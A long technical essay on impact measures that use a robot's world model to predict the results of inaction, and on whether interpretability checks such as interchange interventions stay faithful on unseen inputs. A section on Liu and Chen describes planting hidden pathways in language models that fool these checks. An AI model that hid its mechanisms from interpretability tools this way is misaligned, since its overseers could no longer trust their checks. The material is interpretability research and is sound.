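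The moments for stopping should also be random. Suppose half of all leaning blocks rest against a support that the robot's camera can't see but its human operator can. The operator steadies the unsupported blocks and leaves the others alone. The records then contain many leaning blocks followed by no-ops, none of which fall. A network trained on them will predict that a leaning block stays up if the robot does nothing, although half of them would fall if the robot always did nothing. More such records would only make the network more confident in this wrong prediction. If the robot instead stops at random moments, supported and unsupported blocks will appear among the no-ops in their true proportions. At a stopping rate of 1%, 10,000 encounters with leaning blocks would yield about 100 no-ops and about 50 fallen blocks.

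Collecting real no-ops is a small burden with blocks. It would be unacceptable for a car on a winding road, so the designer would have to collect them in a simulator and rely on the simulator's accuracy.

### What more data cannot settle

Suppose the designer has collected unlimited no-ops at random moments, and the network predicts the exact probability of every outcome of every action. Even then, the network can't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion, as the proofs in *WhatIf* and *Counterfactual World Models* show.

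The gap is easy to calculate in the two structural models from *WhatIf*. With a no-op as the second action, both models give the state U, where U is the hidden disturbance, if the robot acts. If it doesn't, the first model gives U and the second gives −U. Replacing the action with a no-op therefore changes the outcome by 0 in the first model and by −2U in the second. The change in the second model averages zero because U is negative as often as positive.

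The table compares the two models with a common shortcut, in which the designer uses an accurate network to sample one outcome for the action and a separate one for the no-op.

| Quantity | First model | Second model | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of switching to the no-op | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average distance between outcome and baseline | 0 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Chance that switching lowers the next state by more than 1 | 0% | 31% | 24% |

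A distance-based impact measure should equal 0 if the first model is true and 1.60 if the second is. Separate draws give 1.13, which is wrong in both cases. Observing the actual outcome doesn't help without another assumption, because the two models still give opposite baselines.

If a network generates outcomes from random numbers, one can infer which number fits the observed outcome and reuse it to predict the no-op baseline. *Counterfactual World Models* shows that this baseline can be wrong even when every predicted probability is right. One can reverse the sign of the random number whenever the action is a no-op and leave it alone for all other actions. Every predicted probability stays the same, so no test on recorded transitions would detect the change, but the reused number now leads to a different baseline. The ambiguity disappears only when the environment has no hidden randomness.

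### Two assumptions that fill the gap

*Counterfactual World Models* assumes that the action and the disturbance push on the system as separate forces, like a boat's engine and the current. Over a short time h, each push changes the state by an amount roughly proportional to h. One push can alter the other's effect only through the change it has already caused, so their interaction is proportional to h². Changing the action therefore shifts the outcome by nearly the same amount whatever the disturbance, which justifies adding the network's predicted difference to the observed outcome. The remaining error, as a fraction of the variance due to the disturbance, shrinks in proportion to h², so halving the time step cuts it to about a quarter.

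The assumption fails if the disturbance scales the command's effect, as in a worn motor. Suppose a command of 10 moves an object 9 centimeters on average, but today the motor is weak and moves it 7. The network correctly predicts the average movement, which is 9 for the command and 0 for the no-op. The corrected baseline is 7 + 0 − 9 = −2, as if the object would have moved backwards 2 centimeters by itself. The true baseline is 0, because even a worn motor does nothing without a command. The method would therefore compute an impact of 9 centimeters instead of the true 7.

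Ordinary data can expose this failure. If outcomes vary after a command but not after a no-op, the effect of the command must differ between occasions. But equal variation doesn't prove that the effect is constant. If the outcome is U after a no-op and −U after the command, the two vary equally, but the effect is −2U, which changes with U.

Contact is another exception, because in Push-T a small disturbance can determine whether the robot touches the block. For three measures of the block's velocity, the correction explained 5.6%, −15.5% and −44.4% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes, where a negative figure means it did worse than always guessing the mean. Predicting the average outcome for the alternative action, without using the observed outcome, explained 20% to 39%. These calculations used exact averages from the simulator, so a better network would not have helped.

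*WhatIf* relies on a different assumption, that an action affects the world only through a graph of contacts between objects. Its model infers hidden conditions, such as mass, friction and chance disturbances, from what happened. It then redraws the graph for the alternative action and predicts the result under the same conditions. Any object that neither action reaches keeps its observed outcome, so a storm outside would add nothing to the robot's impact. This is correct if the graph is accurate. But if the network has not learned that the robot's hand supports the leaning block, the block also keeps its observed outcome, and the baseline omits its fall.

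The model's training includes a consistency check. After predicting the alternative outcome, the model infers the hidden conditions again from that prediction and must recover the original outcome. Both structural models in the example pass. In the second, an outcome of 1.5 implies U = 1.5, which gives −1.5 for the no-op. Working back from −1.5 under a no-op gives U = 1.5 again, which recovers the original outcome. The check can therefore detect an inconsistent model but can't determine which consistent model is true. *WhatIf* describes experiments that would compare its predictions with paired simulator runs, but reports no results.

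### Which impact measures need the individual answer

Some impact measures don't need the missing information. In the building with ten rooms, suppose a storm will flood either room 5 or room 6, each with probability ½. In one structural model, the robot's repair doesn't affect which room floods. In the other, the repair always diverts the water from one of these rooms to the other. Each room floods half the time with or without the repair, so a measure that compares the probabilities gives an impact of 0 in both models. A measure that counts the rooms whose condition differs from the baseline gives 0 in the first model and 2 in the second. With the penalty scale of 2 used earlier, the penalties differ by four points.

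The better answer depends on what the designer wants to prevent. In the second model, the robot floods a room that would have stayed dry, and whoever lives there has a complaint. But nobody's risk has gone up, and someone who chose the repair before the storm had no reason to expect more damage. A penalty can use averages if it is meant to discourage expected harm, but not if it is meant to assign responsibility for a particular flood.

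The following classification follows from the definitions of the measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Are averages enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | Expected rewards after the action and after a no-op | Yes |
| Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty | Probabilities with and without the AI | Yes |
| Lindner and colleagues' proposal | Probability distributions over outcomes | Yes |
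| Relative reachability | What the agent can reach from the actual state and from one baseline state | Only if the designer averages reachability over the possible outcomes of each action first |
| Number of rooms that differ | The actual state and one baseline state | No |
| Halpern's test | The actual events and the same events with the act changed | No |

The policy-training method of Kim and colleagues belongs with the measures that need only averages. It subtracts the return predicted for alternative actions from the return the agent received. The resulting estimate is unbiased under any consistent structural model, and the choice of model affects only its variance. An impact penalty would share this property if it subtracted the number of flooded rooms in the baseline from the actual number, but not if it counted each differing room as a positive amount, because opposite changes would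 then no longer cancel.

If a measure needs the counterfactual for an individual case, the designer can compute it in a simulator by copying the state, running the action in one copy and the no-op in the other, and giving both the same random numbers. The answer is exact for the simulator, but it carries over to the real environment only if, under both actions, the random numbers affect the simulator's outcomes in the same way that chance affects the real ones. If a measure needs only averages, randomly timed no-ops are enough in principle, and the designer can check the network's predictions against the results.

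## Whether a high score on observed inputs predicts fidelity on unseen ones

Even if a world model correctly predicts the results of inaction, a structural model that matched it on recorded scenes may not match it on a no-op. Several groups have studied this kind of failure by simplifying or explaining a network on familiar inputs, then testing the simplification or explanation on inputs chosen to differ from those in a specific way. Their networks processed brackets, computer code and English sentences rather than robot data, and most of the tests did not use interchange interventions.

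### Simplified networks on brackets and code

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to complete strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. To predict which type must close next, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Transformers do this through attention, which sets how much each earlier position contributes to the current prediction. In these networks, the first of two layers computed each position's depth, and the second used the depth to find the matching bracket.

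The second layer compares a vector of 32 numbers for the current position with one for each earlier position. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors in two ways. Dimension reduction kept only the few directions that accounted for most of the variation, and clustering replaced each vector with the center of the nearest cluster. They chose the directions and clusters using 1,000 training strings.

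The simplified network, with only four directions, made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's.

The simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a depth was odd or even, and lost finer differences. A rule that relies on such coarse information can pass one test and fail another. For example, a rule might choose which bracket to close by selecting the most recent opening bracket whose depth has the same parity as the current depth. If strings are never more than two deep, this always gives the right bracket, because the only odd depth is 1 and the only even depth is 2. After the string "([{}]", only the round bracket is still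 open, at depth 1. But the rule selects the curly bracket, which is already closed, because its depth of 3 is also odd.

A third simplification, which didn't depend on any data, gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it over several. It matched the original well on new patterns, but not on strings nested more deeply than those in training. On the deeper strings, the original closed about 75% of the brackets correctly, and the simplified version did slightly better.

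A structural model can therefore lack fidelity to the network because it works better. In an impact measure, such a model might predict the results of inaction more accurately than the world model it came from. But without records of what happens under inaction, a designer couldn't distinguish this from the more worrying case, in which the network is right and the structural model is wrong.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. They tested these networks on JavaScript, PHP and Go, counting only characters that the original network predicted correctly. The gap was largest when they simplified an attention head that helps copy words used earlier in the code. When they reduced this head's vectors from 64 dimensions to 16, the simplified network agreed with the original on 75% of characters in repeated words in Java,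 but on as few as 61% in an unseen language. The gaps were smaller for spaces and keywords, perhaps because nearby characters are enough to predict them.

Some unfamiliar inputs caused no visible loss of fidelity. These included Java functions nested more deeply than those in training, and a task in which networks had to combine the command "jump", which they had seen only by itself, with familiar modifiers. Earlier research had found that networks that do this well represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a simplification fitted to the other verbs should suit it too. This is consistent with Geiger and colleagues' suggestion that a structural model can extend to a new input if the network handles that input with the same internal variables.

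The size of the loss may be partly predictable. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies explanations that describe a network's internal state as a combination of learned features. According to the paper, the loss of fidelity on new inputs is at most

(2/γ) · ‖M_new − M_old‖.

Each M is a matrix of the average products of pairs of activations, γ depends only on the familiar data, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the language models GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, shifts in time changed M less and caused smaller losses than changes of domain or adversarial inputs did. A designer could compute M for a world model's internal states under no-ops without knowing what would really happen. But the formula does not cover structural models with a few named variables, so it could serve only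 as a warning sign.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to label strings of round brackets True or False. Under a counting rule, a string is True if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. A nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so correct answers on such strings can't be used to tell which rule a network has learned. The 1,000 test strings, such as "())(", satisfied only the counting rule.

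All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the test strings, 66 networks always answered True, as the counting rule requires, while 28 gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time. Many others fell in between. In some cases, changing only the initial weights or the order of the training data changed more than 90% of the answers.

Similarly, training a robot's world model twice on the same records could produce two networks that agree on every recorded scene but disagree about what would happen under the no-op. A structural model that matched both networks on the recorded scenes would then be wrong about at least one network's no-op prediction.

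Another 18 networks followed neither rule on the test strings. They answered True if the string began with an opening bracket and False if it began with a closing one. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it gets only 75% of those right (every True string and half of the False ones).

Li and colleagues hypothesize that the networks learned the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on strings like those in the training data. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty that tends to remove unneeded connections. The 60 single-layer networks trained with weight decay all followed the counting rule. Single-layer networks that ended up counting had also often passed through a stage when their test accuracy matched the shortcut's.

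If the hypothesis is right, a structural model that only counts brackets could predict such a network's output on every familiar string yet leave out the shortcut. A world model might also keep a shortcut it learned early, such as predicting that nothing moves, and use it when the robot is idle.

Li and colleagues then made every attention head spread its attention evenly, to see how much the networks depended on their attention patterns. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. On the test strings, it had substantial effects, moving some networks towards the nesting rule and others away from it. The correlation between the effects on the two kinds of string was only 0.24.

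One possible explanation is that the networks have backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but are unreliable elsewhere. An interchange intervention replaces information instead of removing it, but a backup could hide a component's role in the same way. The experimenter would see little change in the output and leave the component out of the structural model, even though the network depends on it in unfamiliar cases.

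### Predictions that survived a failed causal test

The attention patterns on familiar strings were still a good predictor of a network's behavior on the test strings. Some networks had a head whose attention separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all the others. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on more than half of the test strings. But about a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head.

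One type of head always attended to the positions that broke the nesting rule. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention of networks with this type, the networks followed the rule less often, as one would expect if the head helped to apply it. A second type attended to those positions only if the string also ended at one, and otherwise attended to the other positions. Networks with this type followed the rule more often after flattening, so the head had interfered with applying the rule, even though it was about as good a sign of the rule as the first type.

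Some heads also changed roles. A quarter of those classified as the second type on familiar strings consistently attended to the rule-breaking positions on the test strings. An alignment map that labeled these heads by their behavior on familiar strings would have described them wrongly.

Li and colleagues also tested whether such signs could predict which rule held-out networks followed. The table gives the AUC-ROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

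| Information used for the prediction | Networks set aside at random | Networks with training settings not used to fit the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a head tracks the nesting rule | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of the attention patterns | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers and heads, and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings predicted the rule best when the predictor had already seen similar networks, but they were almost useless for new settings, where the attention patterns retained some predictive value.

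In a second experiment, 79 language models turned statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb would begin with "Doesn't". Attention to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted which rule a model followed (AUC-ROC 0.76). Disabling the heads responsible for this attention changed the results by less than one percentage point, so the heads neither helped nor interfered here. The reversal in the bracket experiment may therefore not be typical.

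These methods need a large group of networks with known behavior on the unfamiliar inputs, but a designer usually has only one world model. Running that model is an easier way to find out what it predicts for a particular no-op. Signs in the familiar data would be more useful as a warning that the model may have learned the wrong rule, before anyone has listed the cases where that matters.

### Which measures detect a wrong explanation

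How researchers score agreement also affects which mistakes they find. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 30 measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a predator-prey population, a gene network, a transformer with a known algorithm and the MOS 6502 processor. Each system had a valid high-level explanation and several deliberately broken ones. A good measure had to give the valid explanation an error of at most 0.10 and each broken one an error of at least 0.15.

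Some of the measures compare outputs, some compare how outputs respond to input changes, and others compare the information in internal states. Measures based on causal abstraction, which intervene on both models, were best at separating valid explanations from broken ones.

Méloux and colleagues then built six small tests in which a broken explanation looks right under ordinary observation. They compared interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with their own measure, the causal abstraction error, which sets variables directly to chosen values instead of copying values from another run. It also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, to check that they have no effect.

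| Fault in the explanation | IIA | Causal abstraction error without disturbing omitted parts | Full causal abstraction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted variable affects the outcome | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| An omitted backup path, normally silent, can affect the outcome | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| An internal variable is wrong, and a later equation compensates | Missed | Detected | Detected |
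| A supposed intermediate cause has no effect | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The rule is wrong for an internal value that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| A real intermediate cause appears as a mere side effect | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The third fault shows that an explanation can have a perfect IIA and still contain an error that matters. The system computes m = 2x and then outputs m + 3. The broken explanation computes m = 3x and then outputs (2/3)m + 3. If x is 2, m is 4 in the system and 6 in the explanation, but both output 7. Copying m from another run doesn't reveal the fault, because the system gets its own value of m from that run, the explanation gets its own, and the outputs still agree. If m were the depth of water in a room and an impact measure read it from the explanation, the depth would be 50% too high.

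Two of the IIA results are surprising. IIA detected the fifth fault, but a swap copies values from actual runs, so it should do this only if random noise in the variables happened to produce the missing value. IIA missed the sixth fault, but a swap should have detected it, because changing the intermediate variable changes the system's output and not the explanation's. IIA's total of two out of six may therefore depend on how Méloux and colleagues implemented it.

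The full causal abstraction error passed all six tests, but its inventors also designed the tests. They built the alignment maps by hand, whereas an interpretability researcher has to search for one. The inventors acknowledge that their measure doesn't rule out a map contrived to pass. Most of the ten larger systems had no omitted parts to disturb, so the evidence for including such disturbances in the measure comes mainly from the small tests.

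A result obtained with a good measure may also fail under other conditions. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues compared a simulated gas with two textbook laws that predict pressure from volume and temperature. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't interact, while the Van der Waals equation allows for their size and attraction. At a density of 0.05 in the simulation's units, their errors were 0.023 and 0.014, respectively. As density rose, the ideal gas law's error increased steadily, while the Van der Waals equation's error stayed below 0.05 up to higher densities. Above a density of 0.45, both laws failed, with errors close to 1.

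The low-density results alone gave little reason to prefer either law or to expect either to fail. The Van der Waals equation did hold over a wider range, which supports the view that a better account of the mechanism carries over to more cases. But no one could have inferred that range from the low-density scores.

Rare faults also take many tests to find. In experiments on a transformer that ranks numbers, the number of interventions needed to detect a fault grew in proportion to its rarity. If a fault appears in one of every 1,000 random tests, it takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

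### Why another experiment came out differently

These results seem to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that causal variables identified on familiar prompts help predict whether a language model will answer unfamiliar ones correctly. However, the experiments differed in what they changed and what they tried to predict.

| Study | What changed in the unfamiliar inputs | What the researchers tried to establish |
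|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Bracket patterns, nesting depth or programming language | Whether a simplified network still agrees with the original |
| Li and colleagues | Two rules that had always agreed now disagree | Which rule the network follows |
| Huang and colleagues | Details such as names, currency or wording, while the right method stays the same | Whether the network's answer is correct |

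Huang and colleagues also had more information. Their methods read the network's internal state on the unfamiliar prompt, whereas Li and colleagues made predictions from familiar strings alone.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how a language model's behavior would change if someone edited its prompt, which is closer to an inaction baseline. AI agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted the effects of the edits no better than agents that only read the transcript. This suggests that access to a network's internal states isn't enough by itself to predict counterfactuals. The result doesn't count directly against causal abstraction, because the tools were not structural models tested with swaps.

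### From brackets to world models

The bracket networks were tiny and had exact rules to learn, so a designer can't use their results to estimate how much fidelity a robot's structural model would lose under inaction. But the results show that the loss can be large even when agreement on familiar inputs is almost perfect. The code experiment and the two language models in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer* make it less likely that this happens only in toy problems.

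Replacing an action with a no-op can resemble either kind of shift. For a dish on a moving belt, which the robot doesn't affect, the no-op is like a new currency symbol. For a leaning block that the robot has always steadied, the no-op is more like the string "())(", because two rules fit the recorded scenes and the no-op is the first case where they give different predictions. The results on brackets are therefore most relevant to damage that the robot has been preventing.

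These experiments also didn't measure how disagreements build up over an inaction rollout. If a structural model agrees with the network on 99% of single steps under inaction, disagreements are independent, and any disagreement puts the two on different trajectories, they would still agree after 69 no-ops only about half the time. Agreement could fall much less if small disagreements about a block's position fade instead of growing, but a one-step score can't show whether they do.

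Friedman and colleagues compared their networks on unfamiliar strings. A designer who similarly compares the structural model with the world model on unrecorded no-ops should test the later states of an inaction rollout as well as the first no-op. The designer should also compare the models under interventions on the network's internal state, since two models can give the same output for different reasons, as in the example with m.

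## Whether interchange tests already reach states the network never visits

An interchange intervention combines internal values from two runs, and sometimes no single input would produce that combination. For example, in the conjunction network that was right on every input, one swap set the hidden units to 0.45 and 0.50, which never occur together. A defender of these tests can therefore say that they already reach internal states outside the data, even if every base and source is a recorded scene.

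The argument looks promising for the robot. Its records contain leaning blocks that it steadies and upright blocks that nobody touches. If the world model stores the lean and the robot's hand in separate places, a tester can copy "no hand" from an upright scene into a leaning one. The network then has to predict what happens to a leaning block without support, which is the case the impact measure needs and the records lack.

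The defender's best evidence comes from Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on records of games and then edited its internal state until a probe's output changed for one tile of the board. In 1,000 test cases, legal play could never lead to the edited board. After the edits, the network's predictions of the legal next moves on those boards contained 0.06 errors on average, compared with 2.59 for its predictions before the edits. The network thus applied the rules correctly to positions it could never have met. But the edits were guided by a probe rather than made by swapping states, and each changed only one tile.

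### Why swaps leave the familiar region

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call an internal state natural if the network reaches it on ordinary inputs, and divergent if it does not. They use a circle to show that swaps can produce divergent states.

Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the center, one state is at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), both on the edge. A swap that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r). Its distance from the center is

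√(r² + r²) = r√2,

or about 1.41r, so the new state is outside the disc.

A more general theorem in the same paper shows that the only convex regions that swaps never leave are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, every value of one coordinate occurs with every value of the others. Swaps therefore reach new states only if some combinations are missing from the data, as "leaning" with "no hand" is for the robot. A learned rotation of the axes can prevent this for a tilted box but not for a disc, whose shape is unchanged by rotation.

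Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence that three common methods cause in language models. One adds the average difference between two groups of states, another reconstructs states from a list of learned features, and the third, a version of distributed alignment search, is the only one that swaps values. They compared natural and altered states using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one collection must move, on average, to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. They stress that divergence alone doesn't make the methods invalid.

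### Departures that make no difference

Some divergence has no effect on what the network does next. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't change the next layer's result even if it moves the state far from the states the network naturally produces.

A swap can have this effect too. Suppose later layers use only the sign of one value, which is 0.2 in scenes with light blocks and 0.9 in scenes with heavy ones. Copying 0.2 into a scene with heavy blocks creates a combination that never occurs naturally. The sign is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

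Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless, at least for claims about the computation as a whole. But it doesn't help the defender, because if the later layers respond to the new state exactly as they would to a familiar one, the test provides no evidence about how the network handles unfamiliar states. A swap can extend a test beyond the data only if it changes something the later layers use.

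### Right answers through silent units

That kind of change carries a different risk, which Grant and colleagues call pernicious divergence. The altered state may activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, and that pathway may produce the expected answer.

Their example is a circuit with four input values, h₁ to h₄, and three units:

- Unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
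- Unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The circuit replaces negative results with zero (ReLU) and adds the units. A positive total means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the average A state and the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | h₁ to h₄ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
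|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, altered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, altered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered states count as A, so the intervention appears to work, but only case 1 involves a hidden pathway. In case 1, unit 1 receives 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 and outputs zero. The whole total comes from unit 3, which receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 but outputs zero in all four natural states. In case 2, unit 3 receives −0.5 and outputs zero, and the decision changes through unit 1, which is also active in natural A states.

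Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states and checking whether the decision stays the same. In both cases that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and its total is zero. Case 2 therefore fails the check too, although it involves no silent unit. Failing the check is weak evidence of a hidden pathway, because the midpoint between the two natural A states doesn't itself count as A.

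This intervention adds an average difference, but a true swap can go wrong in a similar way. In another of the paper's examples, the decision depends on the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and h₁ always equals h₂ in natural states, so the two cancel. The base is (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the source gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, exactly the source's output. The reverse swap works too. A tester who believed that h₂ alone held the decision would count both as successes, although the decision on natural inputs comes from h₃ and h₄. Grant and colleagues think such perfect cancellation is unlikely in practice.

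### A change that appears only later

A hidden pathway can also leave the output correct in the tested context and wrong in another. Grant and colleagues extend their circuit to three classes and add a number c that represents the context. The class with the highest score wins, and A wins any tie with B:

- Score for A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- Score for B = 0.25
- Score for C = unit 3 + c − 1

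For the altered state in case 1, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network outputs A when c is at most 0.75, and C above that. In natural states unit 3 is zero, so C scores c − 1 and cannot have the highest score unless c exceeds 1.25. (The paper uses a more conservative bound of 1.) At c = 1, the network outputs C for the altered state but gives its usual output for every natural state.

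A tester who tried only small values of c would see nothing wrong. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioral change and note that ruling it out would require testing every possible context. An inaction rollout makes the problem more pressing, since each no-op can bring the swapped state into a new context. A swap that predicts the first no-op correctly may no longer do so at the tenth.

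### An older dispute about learned directions

Researchers had argued about hidden pathways before. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that copies its input to units 1 and 3 while unit 2 stays at zero. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so it equals the input.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the internal states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Unit 1 has no effect on the output, and unit 2 is never active on natural inputs. Yet swapping along the diagonal between these two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. That match alone would suggest that the network stores its input along the diagonal.

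Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. To detect it, they remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and see whether the swap still works. They examined a direction in GPT-2 small that distributed alignment search had found and that seemed to encode which of two names came first. Swapping along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% once that part was removed. Swapping the entire layer slightly strengthened the preference.

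Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showed that unit 3 in the small network also fails this check, even though both sides agree that it carries the signal. After the removal, swapping along unit 3 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also pointed out that the swap in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they took as a failure to find any relevant structure. They argued that such pathways are facts about how networks represent information and that "illusion" is the wrong word for them. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of about half matters even if the answer stays the same, because several components may contribute to the answer.

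Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of swapping a state's perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole state. In the small network, the diagonal contributes +4, the direction perpendicular to it within the same two units contributes −4, and unit 3 contributes +4, for a total of +4, which is the actual difference between the two outputs. The first two contributions cancel on every natural input, but swapping along the diagonal alone breaks that cancellation.

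Across fourteen language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that swapping learned directions often had a larger effect than swapping the whole state, mostly because the training objective rewarded larger effects. They recommend comparing every learned swap with a whole-state swap. The comparison is useful because a complete layer copied from another run is a natural state. For the same reason, though, swapping a complete layer only reproduces the source's output and tests no new combination.

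### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful swaps used a hidden pathway. So in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with about seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt but could affect the answer when an intervention pushed the internal state out of its usual range. Switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them.

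On a task in which the model had to choose "he" or "she", misleading successes, which used a planted pathway, tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones. Treating greater distance as a sign of a misleading success therefore did worse than guessing, with an AUC-ROC of 0.21 to 0.46 across two standard distance measures, where guessing gives 0.5. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes switch the model's choice.

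Optimization made the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on models with the more detectable kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task came mainly through those pathways. On subject–verb agreement, where the natural signal is stronger, the share ranged from below 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in the largest model. In the worst of these cases, a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would be weak evidence about the natural mechanism.

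These pathways were artificial, so the percentages don't show how common the problem is. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with the standard methods relied on later neurons leaving their usual ranges. When Liu and Chen barred the search from the most promising directions, the rate rose to about 30% in one setting, agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. Their check caught most of the planted pathways that drove individual neurons out of range, but almost none in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The low rates are therefore reassuring only about the first kind of pathway.

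### Keeping swapped states close to natural ones

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy called the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, the experimenter works out which values the variables should have afterwards, finds natural states with all of those values, and averages them. If ĥ is the swapped state and h* is this average, the loss is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*).

The first term penalizes distance from the average, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Adding a small amount of this loss to the search in a seven-billion-parameter language model reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

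A modified version applies the loss only to the parts of the state that hold the structural model's variables. Grant and colleagues tested it on artificial states from ten classes, with two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions. Training the alignment on the network's outputs gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the meaningful dimensions and an IIA of 0.997. Training it on the modified loss alone gave a distance of 0.007 and an IIA of 0.9988.

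Alignments trained with the modified loss also transferred better than those trained on outputs. Grant and colleagues divided eight of the classes into a tightly packed cluster and a widely spaced one, trained an alignment on each, and measured its IIA on the other. Across 30 alignments, IIA on the other cluster was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each increase of 0.1 in the training distance. But they trained a separate classifier for each cluster, so although the experiment shows that an alignment can carry over between similar tasks, it doesn't show what a single network does with states unlike its training data.

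They acknowledge that they have tried the modified loss only in simple settings and that it reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike. A smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out, as Liu and Chen's results confirm. The paper also doesn't offer a principled way to tell which divergence is harmful for a given claim.

### What a real no-op would do inside the network

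A swapped state is useful for an impact measure if it resembles the state the network would enter when given the no-op, not merely if it is new. Suppose one layer of the robot's world model holds three values. The first records whether the block leans, and the second records whether the robot's hand is on it. The third, already computed from the first two, is 1 if the block leans and the hand is not on it. Later layers predict a fall only if the third value is 1.

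| State | Leaning | Hand | Third value | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: a leaning block that the robot steadies | 1 | 1 | 0 | Stays up |
| Source: an upright block that nobody touches | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stays up |
| Base with the hand value from the source | 1 | 0 | 0 | Stays up |
| Leaning block with a real no-op | 1 | 0 | 1 | Falls |

The swap creates a state that appears nowhere in the records, as the defender says, but no real input, including the no-op, produces that state. A structural model in which blocks fall only when pushed would pass this test and still be wrong about the network's prediction for inaction. If the tester had made the swap one layer earlier, before the network computed the third value, the network would have predicted the fall and exposed the mistake. The tester can't tell from the swap's result alone which of these situations applies.

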